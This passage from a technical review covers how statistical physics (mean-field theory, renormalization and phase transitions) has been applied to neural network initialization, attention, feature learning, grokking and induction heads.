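The toy model's features are also independent of one another, whereas in text a topic, a style and a language often occur together. In the 2022 experiments, the model gave features that tended to be active together perpendicular directions if the layer had room. If it did not, the features sometimes merged into a single direction that represented their sum. If all features are always active together, one direction is enough to show whether they are present, and the number of features does little to predict the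 width a layer needs.

The toy model also only has to return its input, while the layers of a language model compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues showed that some computation is possible in superposition by training 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 sparse features. But computing features can require far more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit for certain families of logical functions. Representing the outputs needs a width that grows only logarithmically with their number, but a fixed-depth network that can compute any function in the family needs a width that grows at least roughly as the square root of that number.

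## Mean-field theory and renormalization

In the Hopfield network, theorists treated the crosstalk as Gaussian noise and calculated its strength from self-consistent equations. Researchers have used the same mean-field argument to describe networks without an energy function, the training of very wide networks, and attention.

### Random networks and the onset of chaos

Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, studied N neurons with random weights. If xᵢ is the state of neuron i, the network follows

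dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ),

where the weights Jᵢⱼ are independent bell-curve numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N. The weight from neuron j to neuron i has nothing to do with the weight in the other direction, so the network has no energy that always falls, and it need not settle.

If g is small, all activity dies out. Close to this silent state, tanh(x) is nearly x and the equation is linear. The silent state is stable as long as no eigenvalue of the weight matrix has a real part above 1. For large N the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius g, so the silent state becomes unstable at g = 1. Mean-field theory describes what happens beyond that point:

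1. The summed input to a neuron has many nearly independent terms, so it behaves like a random Gaussian signal.
2. Such a signal is fully described by its autocorrelation, which measures how similar it is to itself a time τ later. For the input, this is g² times the average of tanh(x(t)) tanh(x(t+τ)) over all neurons.
3. All neurons are statistically alike, so a single neuron driven by this signal must reproduce the average.

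If C(τ) is the autocorrelation of x, the result is

C(τ) − C″(τ) = g² ⟨ tanh(x(t)) tanh(x(t+τ)) ⟩,

where x(t) and x(t+τ) are Gaussian with variance C(0) and covariance C(τ). One equation for one function replaces N coupled equations.

Below g = 1, the only solution is C = 0. Above it, there is a solution in which C(τ) decays to zero, so the neurons fluctuate forever and gradually lose any resemblance to their earlier states. *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (Kadmon, 2024) describes the proof that the only stable solution is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. The neurons are deterministic, so the only source of randomness is the fixed weights.

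The order parameter C(0) grows continuously from zero, and the fluctuations become very slow close to g = 1, as they do near many phase transitions in matter. But the network does not obey detailed balance, so, as Kadmon notes, the usual classification of phase transitions does not strictly apply. *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks* (2012) reports that the average number of stationary states jumps from one to exponentially many at the transition. These states resemble the many energy minima of a spin glass, but they are not minima themselves because the network has no energy function.

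The method, dynamic mean-field theory, came directly from spin glasses. Sompolinsky had helped develop it for them in 1981. It follows the spins through time without using replicas. The four-page 1988 paper gives only the main steps. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) sets out the full derivation, and Crisanti confirmed that it is largely the same as the original. Others extended the theory to networks that receive input. *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (2016) showed that a fluctuating input suppresses chaos, so the transition occurs at a much larger g than the stability argument predicts.

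The 1988 paper calculated only the fastest rate at which differences grow. A network of N neurons has N such rates, called Lyapunov exponents. Their full distribution remained an open problem until Clark (2026) solved it in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*. The AI model GPT-6 Astra produced the initial derivation. The final version uses the cavity method, this time adding a neuron instead of a training example. It shows that the number of directions in which differences grow is proportional to N. Earlier simulations had found that the chaotic activity has less than about a tenth as many dimensions as the network has neurons.

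### Signals in deep networks

Suppose that time moves in whole steps and the neurons keep nothing of their previous state. The update is then xᵢ(n+1) = Σ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ(n)), which is also how a signal passes from layer n to layer n+1 of a deep network, except that the deep network has different weights in each layer. With random weights, the variance q of the signal changes from layer to layer according to

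new q = g² ⟨ tanh²(√q z) ⟩,

where z is a standard bell-curve variable. If two inputs differ slightly, each layer multiplies the squared difference by

χ = g² ⟨ tanh′(√q z)² ⟩.

At g = 2, q settles at about 2.12 and χ is 1.36. A tiny difference therefore grows by 17 percent per layer and is about 2,300 times as large after 50 layers. At g = 0.9, the signal itself shrinks by at least 10 percent per layer, leaving at most half a percent after 50 layers.

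Both cases are bad for training. Backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights, so the gradients also grow or shrink by a factor of about √χ per layer. In 2016 Ben Poole and colleagues worked out the ordered and chaotic phases of deep networks. In 2017 Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the deepest trainable networks lie close to the boundary, where χ = 1. Researchers can therefore use the theory to choose the initial weights.

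A ReLU neuron sets the negative half of its signal to zero, which halves both the signal's mean square and the squared differences, so g² must be 2 and the weights must have a variance of 2/N. With a variance of 1/N, the signal's variance would fall by a factor of about a million in 20 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues had already derived the 2/N rule in 2015 by requiring the variance to stay constant, without reference to chaos. The theory from physics explained the rule and extended it to other kinds of neurons. Transformers are less sensitive to the choice of variance, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it and normalization keeps the signal's size steady.

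### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

These calculations describe a network before training. To describe learning, theorists often let the width go to infinity, and there are two main ways to do this. For a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, they are

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)  and  f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

where φ is the nonlinear function and the weights start as random numbers of size about 1. Suppose that training has to change the output by 1, and that every neuron contributes by shifting its weights by δ in a useful direction. The output changes by about √N δ with the factor 1/√N and by about δ with the factor 1/N. In a network of 10,000 neurons, δ is therefore about 0.01 in one case and 1 in the other.

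With the factor 1/√N, the weights barely move in a very wide network, so its features φ(wᵢ·x) stay as they were at the random start. The output then depends linearly on the changes in the weights, which makes the network a *kernel method*, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed similarity measure K(x, x′), the kernel. Sandbrink and colleagues call this lazy learning. It is much easier to analyse than other kinds of training. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, note that rescaling the output can make even a finite-width network behave this way.

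With the factor 1/N, called the *mean-field limit* when the network is very wide, the weights move by an amount that does not shrink with width, and the network learns features. Each neuron has a negligible effect on the output but responds to the combined output of all the neurons, much as a spin responds to the magnetization. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren tested this on a small task with two input variables. They trained a wide network, froze it, and then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each responding only to the frozen network. Together, the new neurons had the same distribution of weights as the old ones and a very similar loss. When the frozen network was not a self-consistent solution, the new neurons did not reproduce it.

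Kernel methods can learn to recognize handwritten digits. But Dmitry and Lauren report that the known kernel versions only memorize the examples in modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) gives the usual criterion for feature learning, that the features change during training. A real network has finite width, so it belongs to neither limit, though its behaviour on a given task may resemble one of them. In 2022 Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan used dynamic mean-field theory, the 1988 method, to derive equations for how the kernels of a wide network evolve as it learns features.

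### Carrying learning rates from small models to large ones

The mean-field limit is useful for setting the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A bad choice wastes a training run, and trying many values on the largest models is too expensive. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how initial weights and learning rates must depend on width for every layer to keep learning features as the network grows. Their *maximal update parametrization*, or μP, agrees with the mean-field limit for a single hidden layer and extends it to deep networks.

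The main rule is that, with the common optimizer Adam, the learning rate η for hidden layers has to be proportional to 1/N to keep the effect of a training step the same as the width N grows. A neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of N inputs, each of size about 1. If the initial weights are random with variance 1/N, most of the terms cancel and the sum is about 1. Training changes the weights in ways that are correlated with the inputs, so these changes do not cancel. Adam changes each weight by about η, however large the gradient is, so one step can change the sum by about Nη. At η = 0.0001, this is 0.1 for a width of 1,000 but 1 for a width of 10,000, as large as the original sum.

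With this rule, the best setting for a narrow model is close to the best one for a wide model. In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7 percent as much compute as the main training run. Cerebras, a chip company, used μP for some of its open Cerebras-GPT models in 2023, and the developers of the Chinese MiniCPM models used it in 2024. The largest AI companies publish little about how they set their learning rates, so how widely they rely on the rule is hard to know. The rule covers only width. Depth, batch size and the length of training need separate rules, and Bordelon and colleagues proposed one for the depth of residual networks in 2023.

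### Attention paths

In *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*, Tiberi, Mignacco, Sompolinsky and colleagues (2024) applied mean-field methods to a model close to a transformer. The model has L attention layers with H heads each. Information can pass through any one head in each layer, and each such route is called an *attention path*. There are Hᴸ paths in total, so two layers with four heads each have 4² = 16.

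For each path π, the heads apply their attention patterns one after another to the input tokens, which produces a mixture ξ_π(x) of those tokens. The value weights along the path multiply together into a single vector of *effective weights* v_π. Leaving out constants and an initial projection of the tokens, the output is

f(x) = Σ v_π · ξ_π(x),

summed over all paths. The order parameter is a matrix with one entry for each pair of paths,

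U_πρ = (1/N) ⟨ v_π · v_ρ ⟩,

where N is the width. Its diagonal entries show how strongly the network uses each path, and the others show how far the effective weights of two paths point in the same direction.

Tiberi and colleagues do not follow the training step by step. They assume that the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution in which the energy is the squared error on P training examples, with a preference for small weights. The average prediction is then that of a kernel method with the kernel

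K(x, x′) = (1/Hᴸ) Σ U_πρ C_πρ(x, x′),

where C_πρ compares the mixture that path π makes from x with the mixture that path ρ makes from x′. In the kernel limit, K would be fixed before the network saw any labels. Here it depends on the labels through U, which minimizes

S(U) = entropy term + α × energy term,  with α = P/N.

The entropy term depends only on the architecture. It pulls U towards the identity matrix, where every path has equal weight and no two paths are correlated. The energy term is

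(1/P) ln det(K + 𝒯I) + (1/P) Yᵀ(K + 𝒯I)⁻¹Y,

where Y is the list of labels, I the identity matrix, and 𝒯 a temperature that allows some training error. Up to constants, this is minus the log-probability of the labels under a Gaussian distribution with covariance K + 𝒯I. It is low when the main directions of K line up with the labels. In an infinitely wide network with a fixed number of examples, α is zero and only the entropy term remains.

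A network with one head per layer shows why there must be several paths. U is then a single number and the entropy term is U − ln U. At 𝒯 = 0 the sum to minimize is

U − ln U + α(ln U + y/U),

apart from a constant, where y measures how large the labels are relative to the path's own kernel. Setting the slope to zero gives U² − (1 − α)U − αy = 0. U is 1 when α = 0, and it is 2 when α = 1 and y = 4. But multiplying the whole kernel by 2 does not change the average prediction at zero temperature, because the factor cancels. The network benefits only when it can change the weights of several paths relative to one another.

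### Testing the path theory

In the first experiment, each input was a noisy sequence generated by a hidden chain of 30 steps that switched between two states. The network had to decide whether the probability of switching at each step was 0.3 or 0.7. It had two layers with two attention heads each, giving four paths, and was trained on 100 examples. Tiberi and colleagues set the attention of one head per layer by hand so that the path through both was useful, and gave the other heads random attention. The useful path alone was about 94 percent accurate, while each of the others alone was no better than guessing.

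At a width of 1,000, where α is only 0.1, U was close to the identity matrix, and two of the random paths made the network less accurate than it was with the useful path alone. At a width of 10, U almost eliminated these two paths. It also gave the third random path a strong negative correlation with the useful one, which helped cancel noise in the tokens. The advantage of this combination grew with more noise.

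The model's scaling with width freezes its features in the infinite limit, so widening it at a fixed number of examples keeps it from learning features it could otherwise learn. This result therefore does not mean that narrow transformers are better in general.

In the second experiment, a network with two layers of four heads each was given two images from different classes, labelled + and −, and had to classify a third. Tiberi and colleagues first trained a network of width 512 in the ordinary way on 528,000 examples of handwritten characters. They kept its query and key weights fixed, then used the theory with 600 examples to calculate U for the remaining weights. The theory agreed well with direct sampling of the weights even at a width of 10, although it is exact only when N and P are infinite.

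The calculated U also resembled the matrix measured in the network trained in the ordinary way. In both matrices, most correlations were between paths that shared a first-layer head, and the signs of the entries mostly agreed. The match was only qualitative, but the measured network's training method and number of examples differed from the theory's, and all its weights were trained.

Tiberi and colleagues used U to decide which heads to remove. A head's score is the sum of |U_πρ| over all pairs of paths that pass through it. Removing the two lowest-scoring of the eight heads, which held 25 percent of the parameters, only slightly reduced accuracy on new characters, without retraining. Accuracy improved on pictures of clothing, which the network had not seen in training. The same method also reduced the size of a larger model with eight heads per layer by 25 percent. Elena Voita and colleagues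 had already shown in 2019 that a few specialized heads contribute most to a translation model's performance and that many others are dispensable. The pruning result is therefore more useful as a test of whether U measures something real than as a way to make models smaller.

The theory needs several simplifications:

- The model is linear in its value weights and has no nonlinear feed-forward layers.
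- Every layer computes its attention from the original input, whereas a transformer computes it from the output of the previous layer.
- The query and key weights are given, so the theory does not explain how a network learns where to attend.
- There are no residual connections.

The missing query and key weights are the most serious gap for interpretability, because much of that research is about why a head attends to one token and not another. Tiberi and colleagues suggest adding nonlinear layers next and expect that stronger feature learning might then appear.

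### Which circuit is most likely?

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, include the learning of query and key weights, though only in a single attention layer and with a rougher method that does not solve the network's equations exactly. They list several ways a network could learn a task, estimate how probable each one is, and predict that the most probable will occur.

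One approach starts from the probability that a network with random weights already computes something close to the right function. The "energy" E is minus the logarithm of this probability. Each training example can raise the log-probability of such networks only by a limited amount, so learning needs a number of examples at least proportional to E. To estimate E, a mean-field approximation replaces each layer's kernel with its average. Each neuron may then stay random, amplify a useful feature, or specialize in it completely.

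Consider a network with d inputs and two hidden layers of N₁ and N₂ neurons that has to learn a cubic function of one direction in the input. If all neurons stay random, E grows as d³. Suppose instead that M neurons in the second layer specialize in the right direction. Each costs about d, but together they reduce the remaining cost to N₂/M, for a total of

Md + N₂/M.

This cost is lowest at M = √(N₂/d). With d = 100 and N₂ = 10,000, ten neurons specialize and the cost is about 2,000, compared with a million if none do. The method gives only the scaling, so the exact numbers mean little. In another solution, the first layer specializes, with a cost of about (N₁N₂d)^(1/3). For the same d and N₂, this cost is lower as long as N₁ is below roughly 1,000. Rubin and colleagues observed specialization move from the first layer to the second in trained networks as they widened the first layer.

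To learn a cubic task, a softmax attention layer with random query and key weights would need a number of examples proportional to cd³, where c is the context length. If H heads specialize, the number grows only as √(Hcd³). In experiments with different context lengths, the learning curves coincided once the number of examples was divided by √(cd³), as predicted.

This method predicts which internal structure will form, but only from among candidates that researchers supply, so it could not find an unexpected circuit by itself. It also describes networks in equilibrium and does not yet cover superposition.

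Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel calculated the exact distribution of the weights in a two-layer network that learns modular addition. Dmitry and Lauren point out that the network's mechanism, which adds numbers using sines and cosines, follows from this calculation. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found the mechanism by reverse-engineering a trained network.

### What renormalization means

Mean-field theory works best when each unit interacts with many others. In a magnet with only neighbouring interactions, fluctuations can occur at every scale at once, and averaging over all spins misses them. *Renormalization* deals with fluctuations one scale at a time. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps of renormalization as *coarse-graining* and *rescaling*. Coarse-graining removes the finest details by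 averaging over them, and rescaling puts the simplified system back into its original form so that one can repeat the procedure.

The Ising chain is the simplest example. Let k = J/T be the strength of the coupling between neighbours. Summing over the two values of a spin s₂ between s₁ and s₃ gives

Σ exp(k s₁s₂ + k s₂s₃) = 2 cosh(k(s₁ + s₃)).

Apart from a constant factor, this equals exp(k′ s₁s₃) with k′ = ½ ln cosh(2k). Removing every second spin this way leaves an Ising chain with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. Repeating this from k = 1 reduces the coupling to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, and it approaches zero. At any temperature above zero, the spins are therefore independent at large enough scales, so the chain has no phase transition.

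Physicists call a quantity *relevant* if it grows under repeated coarse-graining and *irrelevant* if it shrinks. Materials that differ only in irrelevant details behave the same at large scales. Researchers on neural networks use the word "renormalization" for at least three different things, not all of which involve repeated steps.

### Renormalized kernels and penalties

The theory of attention paths uses *kernel renormalization*, which Qianyi Li and Sompolinsky introduced in 2021 for deep networks with linear neurons. The method averages over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. After each step, the remaining problem has the same form, but the kernel is multiplied by a number found by solving a self-consistent equation. In the attention model, the matrix U replaces this number. As in the Ising chain, each step eliminates some variables and adjusts the strength of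 what remains. But the procedure ends after a few layers, and its aim is to predict the network's output, not to find which properties persist at large scales.

Atanasov and colleagues renormalize a single number, the penalty in *ridge regression*. This method fits N weights to P examples by minimizing the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. With few examples, the fit behaves on average as if there were unlimited data and a larger penalty κ, where

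κ = λ / (1 − (1/P) Σ ηₖ/(ηₖ + κ)),

and ηₖ is the variance of the inputs along their k-th main direction. The regression learns directions whose variance is well above κ and mostly misses those well below it.

If all the variances are 1 and λ is close to zero, κ is N/P − 1 when there are fewer examples than weights, and zero otherwise. With 1,000 weights and 500 examples, κ is 1, so the fitted weights are on average half their true size even without an explicit penalty. The table gives the error on new inputs for 1,000 weights and label noise of variance 0.1, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1.

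| Examples | κ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 9.91 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.10 |

Adding data at first makes the error on new examples much larger, because a model with just enough weights to fit every training example has to fit the noise too. With still more data, the error falls again. This is one form of *double descent*, which also occurs in neural networks.

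The same formula yields scaling laws, the power laws by which a model's error falls as its data or size increases. When λ is zero and there are more weights than examples, the equation for κ becomes

Σ ηₖ/(ηₖ + κ) = P.

Each term is close to 1 for directions the regression learns and close to 0 for the others, so P examples are enough to learn roughly P directions. If the target's variance along direction k falls as k⁻ᵃ, the unlearned part adds up to about P^−(a−1), as long as the target is not too concentrated in the first few directions. With a = 1.1, the error falls as P^−0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. Exponents of this size are realistic for language models, for which Atanasov and colleagues cite values below 0.1.

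For regression these predictions agree closely with simulations, and Atanasov and colleagues also found a regime in which randomness in the features limits accuracy even when there are more features than examples. But the theory assumes fixed features, as in the kernel limit, while a language model learns its own. It can explain how a power law in the data could cause one in the loss, but it cannot show that this is the cause in a language model. (The crosstalk between features in superposition is a competing explanation for the effect of width.)

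This is renormalization in the sense that interactions replace a bare parameter with an effective one, but it involves no repeated coarse-graining. Other researchers had reached the same error formulas with replicas, the cavity method and random matrix theory. The formulas also imply that the error on new data is (κ/λ)² times the training error, so one can estimate the error on new data from the training data alone. Statisticians have used this estimate, called generalized cross-validation, since the 1970s.

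### Coarse-graining a network's features

Greenspan and colleagues propose using renormalization for interpretability. They would group a network's features into coarser ones, rank these by their effect on a chosen behaviour, and prove a limit on how much the discarded details could change that behaviour. The features found by sparse autoencoders already seem to come in several levels of detail. A small autoencoder may have a single unit for scientists, where a larger one has separate units for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

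So far, applying renormalization to neural networks is a research programme without a working method. In a magnet, the distance between atoms determines which details are fine and which interactions are local. A language model has several possible scales, such as the length of a passage or the variance along a direction of activity, and they need not agree. Nobody knows what principle should govern the rescaling step either. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that neural networks are renormalizable in the strict sense, and they expect rigorous results first in toy models.

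The hardest part is guaranteeing that the simplified description keeps the behaviours that matter. Ranking directions by variance works for ridge regression because the goal there is a low average error. But suppose one input in a million triggers a hidden behaviour in a model. If the direction representing the trigger has a strength of 1 when active and 0 otherwise, its variance is about one millionth, and a cutoff based on variance would discard it. The average error would hardly change, but the simplified description would omit the behaviour that a safety researcher most needs to find. Greenspan and colleagues therefore define relevance by the effect on a particular behaviour, so someone has to decide in advance which behaviours to check.

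## Phase transitions during training

Researchers often call a sudden improvement in a neural network a phase transition. The term has a stricter definition in physics, which only some of the best-known cases in machine learning meet.

### What the term requires

A phase transition needs a control parameter, such as temperature, which an experimenter can set, and an order parameter that responds to it. It must also be possible to enlarge the system without changing its kind, because the change in the order parameter has to become sharper as the system grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a steep curve alone does not establish a phase transition. Experiments on grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples, usually do not define a large-size limit.

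The size of a system matters because it magnifies small differences in probability. In mean-field theory, the probability that the order parameter has the value Φ is roughly proportional to exp(−d S(Φ)), where d is the size of the system and S does not depend on d. Suppose S has two minima, one of them lower by 0.01. The system is about 2.7 times as likely to be near the lower minimum as near the other at d = 100, and e¹⁰⁰ times as likely at d = 10,000. If changing the control parameter makes the other minimum the lower one, the order parameter of a large system jumps to it in a *first-order* transition, like the boiling of water. In a *continuous* transition, the minimum moves away from zero, so the order parameter grows without a jump, as in the Curie–Weiss magnet. A change that stays gradual however large the system becomes is a *crossover*.

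A quantity can also change quickly over time without a phase transition. If a quantity x grows at the rate x(1 − x), starting from one in a million, it takes 11.6 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 4.4 more to reach 0.9. The curve has a long plateau and then a steep rise, even though the system has only one variable.

Since real systems are finite, physicists compare several sizes. The apparent transition point usually shifts with size, as *Transformer-Based Characterization of Criticality in Directed Percolation* (2026) explains, so they extrapolate to find the true one. A common test uses the *Binder cumulant*,

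U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter. In a hot magnet, m follows a bell curve around zero and U is 0. In a cold one, m is close to +m₀ or −m₀ and U is 2/3. At a continuous transition, U hardly depends on size, so the curves for different sizes cross there. The lack of a common crossing may indicate a crossover, according to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), while a deep minimum in U suggests a first-order transition. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) applies the test to a relative of the Hopfield network. Recall fails more and more abruptly as the network grows, and the curves of U cross at nearly the same load.

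### Induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that gives each token information about the token before it. The induction head uses this information to attend to a token that came after an earlier copy of the current one, and raises that token's probability.

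Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. To measure the benefit of a longer context, they compared how well each model predicted the 500th token of a text and the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the gain at the later token rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the later token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump where it fell more steeply than before or after. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs".

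To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues let each attention head mix a token's key with the key of the previous token, so that an induction head needs only one layer. One-layer models, which otherwise gain little from context, then gained much more, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all of the gain. The evidence for large models is weaker, because it is mostly correlational and comes from only about 15 points in training. When those models improved, they might have been learning to combine layers in general, which would help many mechanisms at once.

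Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change and tentatively compare it to melting ice. But they plotted it against training time, and models of different sizes improved by about the same amount in about the same period. The results don't show the change becoming sharper in larger models.

Induction heads may also develop more gradually than the loss suggests. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers had to choose the correct one of two labels in their context. At first they picked one at random, then the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads emerged. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that many heads in this experiment developed gradually, and that their combined effect produced the sharp drop.

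### Grokking over time

Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022. The standard task for studying it is modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performs this task. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Addition modulo 12 works the same way on a clock face. For 9 + 5, the angles are 270 and 150 degrees, which add up to 420. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60 degrees, the position of 2 o'clock.

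For numbers a and b and a modulus P, the network uses the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),  with w = 2πk/P,

and the corresponding one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. With P = 113 and k = 1, a neighbouring wrong answer still scores 0.998 instead of 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, and only the correct answer scores highest for all of them.

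Because they knew the finished algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for its parts in earlier versions of the network. They defined *progress measures*, quantities that change continuously as the mechanism forms. One is the loss when the output keeps only the frequencies the algorithm uses. Another is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, which shows how well the network can do by memorizing. The network first memorized the examples, then gradually built the algorithm while its test performance stayed poor, and finally removed the memorized part. Test performance jumped only in this last stage, because the memorized answers had been interfering with the calculated ones. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a sudden shift inside the network.

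Abrupt transitions matter for AI safety because a harmful ability that appears suddenly is hard to predict from tests of an earlier version of the model. A progress measure could give a warning, but Barez and colleagues note that researchers found nearly all such measures after training, by working backwards from a mechanism they already understood.

### Grokking as a function of data and noise

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) studied networks at equilibrium rather than how they change over time. They trained networks with noise until the weights reached a Boltzmann distribution, then examined how this equilibrium depends on the noise, the amount of data and the network width.

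In their first model, the target is a linear function plus a cubic one, both of a single direction w* in the input. The order parameter is the overlap Φ = w·w* of one neuron's weights with that direction. In the mean-field limit, every neuron has the same distribution exp(−d S(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs. The shape of S depends on the combination

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴ d N),

where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise, N the width, and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. At low u, the only important minimum is at Φ = 0, and no neuron specializes in the right direction. At a critical value of about 30, two more minima, near Φ = +1 and −1, become equally deep.

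The neurons do not all jump at once, because each neuron that specializes reduces the remaining error that drives the others to specialize. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour in a shrinking container, where the droplets that form lower the pressure and keep the rest from condensing until the volume shrinks further. Specialized and unspecialized neurons likewise coexist over a range of u. Although individual neurons jump, the error of the whole network only starts to fall at a definite point.

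In their second model, a network that learns addition modulo 401, this mixed phase extends from a noise level of 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error shrinks by about 30 percent over that range. For the cubic model, they trained 200 networks at each of several scales, increasing the inputs, width and data together. The onset of cubic learning became sharper with scale, as a phase transition requires. At the smallest scale, the networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a kernel method would need about half a million.

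The calculation replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test performance, so it does not derive the delay that defines grokking. The modular-addition model trains on every pair of numbers, so there are no unseen pairs. Rubin and colleagues observe that networks often behave similarly as training time or the amount of data increases, but a transition in one does not prove a transition in the other. The type of transition also depends on the model. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) finds a continuous transition in a different solvable model.

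### Testing grokking at different sizes

A direct size test on transformers came from Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They used the modulus p as the size of the system and the fraction of all pairs in the training set as the control parameter. Changing the width of the network instead, they argue, would have changed the kind of model. Their order parameter compares the variance of the network's internal activity along its five strongest directions with the variance along all the others:

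m = ln( variance in the top five / variance in the rest ).

The quantity m is large when the activity is concentrated in a few directions, as in a network that uses a few frequencies. It was measured at the end of training for 13 primes p from 53 to 251, with 50 runs for each combination of prime and training fraction. As p grew, the change in m became steeper, and the Binder curves crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. A second set of runs, with six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, put the crossing at 0.418 and reduced the spread between crossings from 0.057 to 0.019.

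Bi and colleagues also measured how much m varied between runs. The peak of this variation should keep growing with size at a phase transition but level off at a crossover. Continued growth fitted the data better in both sets of runs. They could not determine the type of transition, because U became strongly negative for the two largest primes, as it does at a first-order transition, but the values of m did not split into two separate groups.

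This is good evidence for a transition, but it doesn't prove there is one. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest. The test of the peaks compares only two formulas, using one peak per prime. The result was weaker with the ten strongest directions than with the five strongest. The network also had a fixed width of 128, so its limited capacity could change the behaviour at much larger p.

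Other work has applied physicists' methods to the time course of grokking. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of different widths and measures how the largest cascades of gradient changes scale with width. The exponent of this scaling rises gradually during training and passes 1 as the network groks. This gradual crossing does not by itself show that grokking is a phase transition. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) controls the overall size of the weights and measures how this changes the delay before grokking.

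### From position to meaning

An attention head can attend to tokens based on their position, for example always the previous one, or based on their content. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) calculates when a single attention layer switches from one to the other.

The main example uses sentences of two tokens, each a vector of d random numbers. A teacher produces the target by mixing the tokens in two ways. The first has a weight of 30 percent and combines 60 percent of each token with 40 percent of the other, regardless of their content. The second has a weight of 70 percent, and its proportions depend on the tokens' content. The student is an attention layer with one trainable weight vector, used for both queries and keys. Each of its inputs also includes a fixed vector that marks the token's position.

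The two order parameters are the overlap m of the trained weights with the position vector and their overlap θ with the teacher's weights. The loss has two important minima, a positional one with m > 0 and θ = 0, and a semantic one with θ > 0 and m = 0. The control parameter α = n/d is the number of training sentences per dimension. The positional minimum is lower when α is small, and the semantic minimum is lower once α passes a critical value. Because the minima are separate, both overlaps jump at that value in the limit of large n and d, so the switch is a first-order transition, similar to the jump to perfect generalization that Györgyi found in 1990.

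A linear layer that can use only positions does better than attention in the positional phase. Attention overtakes it only at or above the α where the semantic minimum falls below the positional one. In simulations, the overlaps varied less between runs as d grew from 10 to 500, and results at d = 1,000 agreed well with the theory.

The calculation describes the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach. Cui and colleagues had to start gradient descent near each minimum to find it. From a random start, training could end in either minimum or get stuck elsewhere. Their derivation also assumes without proof that a message-passing algorithm converges, though the replica method provides an alternative derivation. They note that the language models studied in interpretability research have no comparable limit in which to do such a calculation.

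### Detecting changes in a model's output

In all these cases, someone has to choose an order parameter. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing a model's outputs on either side of each value of a control parameter. The comparison gives a score of 0 if the two output distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A peak in the score marks a candidate transition.

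They first asked models whether a number T is larger than 42 and varied T. Two models trained to follow instructions or chat had a clear peak at 42, while the base models had none. When the prompt was just a number, the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their vocabulary represents numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two. Both peaks reflect real changes in the output, but a one-line program that compares T with 42 would also produce the first.

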